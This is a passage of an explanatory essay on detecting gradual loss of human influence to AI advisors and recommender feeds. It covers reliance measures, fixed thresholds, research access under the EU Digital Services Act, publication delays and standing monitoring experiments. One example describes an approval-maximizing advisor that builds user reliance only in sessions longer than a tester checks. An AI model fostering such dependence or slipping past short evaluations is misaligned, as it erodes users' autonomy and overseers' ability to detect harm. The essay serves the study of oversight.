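Whether the driver is worse off depends on what we measure. Oberman's disempowerment index is what the person could originally have achieved alone minus what they can expect now, with both judged by their original goals. A good app lowers the index because it gets people home faster. But Oberman defines a person's power as what they can guarantee whatever the advisor says, and this falls as reliance grows. A driver who follows the app 74% of the time is fine as long as the app stays good.

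Oberman calls the equation a caricature. It leaves out drivers who use the app's suggestion to form their own plan, and the measure of power holds reliance fixed, whereas a real driver would trust a bad app less. Still, the two measures explain how someone can be well served and dependent at the same time. A test needs to measure both, because it would miss the dependence if it measured only results and would flag every good map if it measured only dependence.

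### Why fix thresholds in advance?

Each of these measurements needs a threshold at which a change counts as a warning. Kulveit and colleagues say we don't yet know the tipping points beyond which human influence is critically compromised. There is no theory from which to derive the right number, so a threshold chosen today would be a judgment about when to investigate.

Fixing the measure in advance prevents people from choosing one to suit the results. If researchers track 20 unrelated indicators and AI affects none of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. A critic of AI could present that indicator as proof of disempowerment. A company could also explain away a real decline by pointing to the indicators that held steady.

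A fixed baseline also makes slow losses visible. Suppose the town's responsiveness starts at 1 and falls by 3% a year, while each measurement has a standard error of 0.1. The change from one year to the next is far too small to notice. If people compare each year only with the one before, responsiveness can fall to 0.54 in 20 years without a warning. Measured against the first year, it would drop below a threshold of 0.8 in year eight.

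The threshold also determines which mistakes are more likely. With the same standard error and an alarm whenever measured responsiveness is below 0.8, a town whose true responsiveness is 1 has about a 2% chance of a false alarm in any one measurement. A town whose responsiveness has fallen to 0.7 has a 16% chance of going undetected. Raising the threshold to 0.9 increases the chance of a false alarm to 16% and reduces the chance of missing the decline to about 2%.

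Carroll and colleagues would accept more false alarms. Their method flags any recommender system that moves users' preferences far from baselines chosen in advance. Those baselines can't cover every harmless change, so the researchers expect to penalize some harmless systems. False alarms are easier to accept if a flag leads to an investigation rather than an immediate ban.

A threshold also has to apply to the right quantity. In the driving example, reliance never rises by more than 4 percentage points in a week, so a weekly limit of 5 points would never trigger an alarm. Limits on single messages are weaker still, because an advisor can build reliance by recommending what a person was already going to do, and such a message changes nothing the limit would measure.

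Even a limit on the total could fail if the test is too short. In one of Oberman's examples, an advisor that maximizes approval never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds, but does in sessions of 16. A tester who examined only 15-round sessions would find nothing wrong and might approve the advisor for many months of use. The threshold must therefore include the length of use.

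## Who can run such tests, and would a warning come in time?

Most of these tests require someone to change what a system does and then observe the people who use it. The company that runs the system can do both whenever it likes. Outsiders need the company's help, software that works without the company's cooperation, or a platform designed to give them access.

### Three ways to run an experiment

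Researchers who work with the company can change the most. The ranking they test applies on phones as well as computers, and only the company could switch off the algorithm for a whole town. But the company chooses its partners and what they may test. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) calls these partnerships "rare, ad hoc, and highly selective". The company can also alter the ranking mid-study, as Meta did with its emergency measures in 2020.

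Browser extensions need only the user's consent, but they can't change what people see in a phone app, so Stray and colleagues recruited people who used social media on a computer. If those people did three-quarters of their scrolling on phones, the new rankings applied to only a quarter of what they saw. Assuming the effect grows in proportion to exposure, the full effect could then be around 0.11 SD instead of 0.027 SD.

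Extensions also lose participants. Of the 17,095 people who installed this one, only 9,386 kept it for a week and completed at least one survey. Technical problems delayed three of the five rankings. Because an extension reorders whatever the platform sends, any change to the platform's algorithm also changes the experiment.

Open platforms are the newest option. On Bluesky, a social network similar to X, outsiders can write their own feeds, apps and moderation services. A researcher can write software that selects and orders public posts, and users can subscribe to that feed inside the ordinary app, including on their phones. The researcher could randomly assign volunteers to different versions of the feed for a year without asking Bluesky. In principle, a whole online community could adopt one feed, which would help measure spillovers.

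Condom-Tibau and colleagues use their own judgment to rate the approaches as low, medium or high on nine properties, such as realism, control and independence from the platform. They argue that open platforms offer a combination of these properties that no earlier method did. But researchers control only their own feed, and participants can switch to another at any time. Most people still use the older, closed platforms, so a result from Bluesky may not apply to TikTok.

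| | With the company | Browser extension | Open platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers can change | Whatever the company agrees to | Posts shown in a computer's browser | Their own feed, app or moderation service |
| Who can take part | Any user of the platform | Computer users who install the software | Users of a smaller network |
| Who can stop it | The company | The company, by changing its site | Mainly the participants, by leaving the feed |

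### What European law lets researchers see

The European Union's Digital Services Act sets special rules for platforms and search engines that at least a tenth of the EU's population visits every month. Article 40 requires these companies to give researchers access to data, but it does not let researchers change a feed.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has two routes for data access. One covers public data, such as posts anyone can see. According to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and use it only to study "systemic risks". These include harm to elections, public health and children.

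The other route covers data that only the company has. Applicants must also belong to a research institution and publish their results free of charge (European Commission, 2025). They apply to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator, which can order the company to hand over the data. Ireland's coordinator handles most of the large platforms.

*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) contains media researcher Axel Bruns's notes on a September 2026 talk about this process by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. According to these notes, researchers might request the profiles a company builds of its users, or records of how it flags problematic posts. They have to work out what a company is likely to store, because the data catalogues that companies publish are still superficial. They must also apply separately for each platform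 they want to study.

Researchers have also asked for the results of companies' A/B tests. These would be the most valuable data for detecting a loss of control, because the companies have already assigned users at random. But such tests usually measure engagement, so researchers would learn little from them about what people believe or whether they are content with how they spend their time.

The act also helps experimenters indirectly by requiring very large platforms to offer at least one recommender system that isn't based on profiling users (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). Researchers can pay volunteers to switch to it, much as Gauthier's team did with X's chronological feed.

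Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data since October 2025, but Bruns reported on September 16, 2026 that no applications had been approved. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) counted 49 applications by May 19. Coordinators have 80 working days to process a request, according to Tech Policy Press' *Time to deliver*, so the deadline for all 49 should have passed by about mid-September. Coordinators may have rejected some and sent others back for changes. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe the rejection of their own request in *If at first you don’t succeed*.

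Even access to public data has taken years of enforcement. The European Commission fined X in December 2025 for breaking the act's transparency rules, including those on researchers' access. According to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has until January 2027 to give eligible researchers free access to public data and let them collect it automatically. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission considered X's plan insufficient.

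In October 2025, the Commission also reached a preliminary finding against Meta and TikTok over researchers' access to public data. Meta has since made binding commitments on two other complaints from the same investigation, about reporting illegal posts and appealing moderation decisions. The Commission's announcement, *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, does not mention researchers.

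### The United States and AI companies

The United States seems to have no equivalent of Article 40, and platforms have cut back the access they give voluntarily. Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that X ended free data access for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, a year later. American researchers can apply under Article 40, but only to study risks in the EU. Otherwise they depend on partnerships, browser extensions and paid volunteers.

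This makes it hard to check whether remedies work. In August 2026, Meta agreed to default time limits and late-night restrictions for American teenagers as part of a legal settlement that still needed a court's approval. Boutopoulou asks who will be able to independently check whether such measures help.

Outsiders have even less access to AI companies' usage data. The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations was possible because some of the researchers worked at Anthropic. Other researchers can build a chatbot on a commercial model and randomize its behavior, as Velez's team did, or ask volunteers to donate transcripts. Donations are a poor way to study rare problems. In the Claude study, about one in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, so researchers would need some 130,000 donated conversations to find 100 of them.

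Article 40 may eventually help here too. In August 2026, the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large services, classifying it as a search engine because the act has no category for AI assistants. OpenAI could therefore dispute whether researchers are entitled to data on conversations that involve no searching, such as one in which a user asks whether to leave a partner.

### How old is a result when it appears?

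Researchers who do get access still need time to analyze their data and get a paper through review. The last column of this table assumes that a company replaces its AI model every four months:

| Experiment | Fieldwork ended | Results appeared | Delay | AI models replaced in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram | December 2020 | July 2023 | 31 months | 7 |
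| Gauthier and colleagues, X | September 2023 | February 2026 | 29 months | 7 |
| Stray and colleagues, three platforms | February 2025 | March 2026 | 13 months | 3 |

Fieldwork adds to the problem because a six-month experiment on an assistant would span at least two models, and its result would mix their effects.

Researchers can avoid some of the delay by releasing preprints. Piccardi's team ran its experiment in the summer of 2024 and released a preprint the same year, although readers then had to judge the work before peer review.

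The delay matters more for some findings than for others. Gauthier's 0.12 SD estimate applies only to the 2023 version of X's algorithm, but the proposed explanation, that people keep following accounts the algorithm showed them, could hold for many later versions. The findings of Epstein's team may already be out of date, because less than two years after the team's fieldwork, X said that its ranking no longer favored replies.

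### What continuous monitoring would change

A platform could instead run a permanent experiment. Suppose it randomly keeps 2,000 users on a feed without personalization and surveys them every month, along with 2,000 users of the normal feed. Everyone also answers the survey once before the split. If these baseline answers have a correlation of 0.8 with later ones, each monthly comparison has a minimum detectable effect of about 0.05 SD. If a new algorithm shifted opinions by 0.1 SD within weeks, the next survey would almost certainly detect it.

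Monitoring saves the time that researchers spend on recruiting, negotiating access and publishing, but a slow drift would still take years to show. At 0.02 SD a year, it would take two and a half years to reach 0.05 SD.

Testing every month also makes false alarms more likely. A stricter threshold can keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% a year, but it raises the minimum detectable effect to 0.07 SD.

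Unlike a faster one-off study, a standing comparison provides a record from before each change, which nobody can collect afterwards. It also measures the combined effect of successive versions, so the earlier data remain useful when a new model is introduced. That combined effect matters more for gradual disempowerment than the effect of any single model.

Companies already have much of what they need to run such tests. Twitter's long-term holdout lacked regular surveys, which are hard to sustain. In the experiment by Stray's team, 16,823 people answered the first survey and only 3,739 answered the last. A monitoring program would have to keep recruiting new people and give each of them a baseline survey before assigning them to a group.

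For AI assistants, finding a comparison group is the bigger problem. Few people would agree to go without an assistant for years, and those who did would be unusual. Companies could instead randomly delay each new model for some users, which would measure the effects of changes between versions but not of what all versions have in common. The test would still miss effects that reach everyone, because they would appear in both groups.

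### Who has reason not to look?

A company that measures harm creates evidence that a court or regulator can use against it. After the March 2026 verdict that held Meta and Google liable for addictive design, a company's lawyers might well advise against testing whether users regret the time they spend. The company still has every reason to test whether a new feed increases that time. Condom-Tibau and colleagues describe the result as a lasting asymmetry in which platforms can test almost anything, while outsiders have few ways to answer their many questions.

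Companies sometimes publish unflattering results, as Twitter did about political amplification and Anthropic did about disempowering conversations. But as long as publication is voluntary, a company that publishes nothing may have found no problem, found one and withheld it, or never looked.

Academics and governments have mixed incentives too. Academics who depend on a company's cooperation may avoid questions that would end it, while those whose reputations rest on warnings may be too quick to see harm. A government that saves money by using AI in its offices has little to gain from a study showing that citizens have lost influence over those offices.

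The Digital Services Act partly addresses this by requiring very large platforms to assess their own risks every year and pay for an independent audit. But Scott and Jahangir (2026) point out in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the resulting reports don't address whether companies are keeping users safe.

### Does a finding lead to a correction?

An audit can also find a problem without leading to a fix. Pornhub's auditor rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, and Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age checks. It argues that the checks would push people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk.

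Scam advertisements are a clearer case because hardly anyone defends them. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta identified the risk of such ads on Facebook and Instagram in its first four annual reports, but the risk remained largely unchanged. The Commission opened its investigation in April 2024 and announced this preliminary finding in December 2026. Meta can still contest it before any fine.

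Regulators have begun to target recommender systems directly. In November 2026, the European Commission told TikTok to change its feed because of a "rabbit hole effect" that it says could expose children and vulnerable users to harmful content (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate".

Companies can act much faster when they want to. X changed how it weighted replies with one adjustment to a formula. Meta earned revenue from the scam ads, and the ragebait may have been driving users away from X, which could explain some of the difference in speed.

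How slow a response can be depends on how fast people are losing influence. In the town whose responsiveness to its residents falls by 3% a year, suppose researchers collect the decisive data when responsiveness reaches 0.8. If publication takes 29 months, as it did for the X experiment, responsiveness is 0.74 when the warning appears. If a regulator then needs another 31 months to reach a preliminary finding, responsiveness is 0.69, and the residents still have most of their influence. If responsiveness falls by 30% a year instead, it is 0.34 at publication and 0.13 at the preliminary finding, when the residents would have little power left to insist on a correction.
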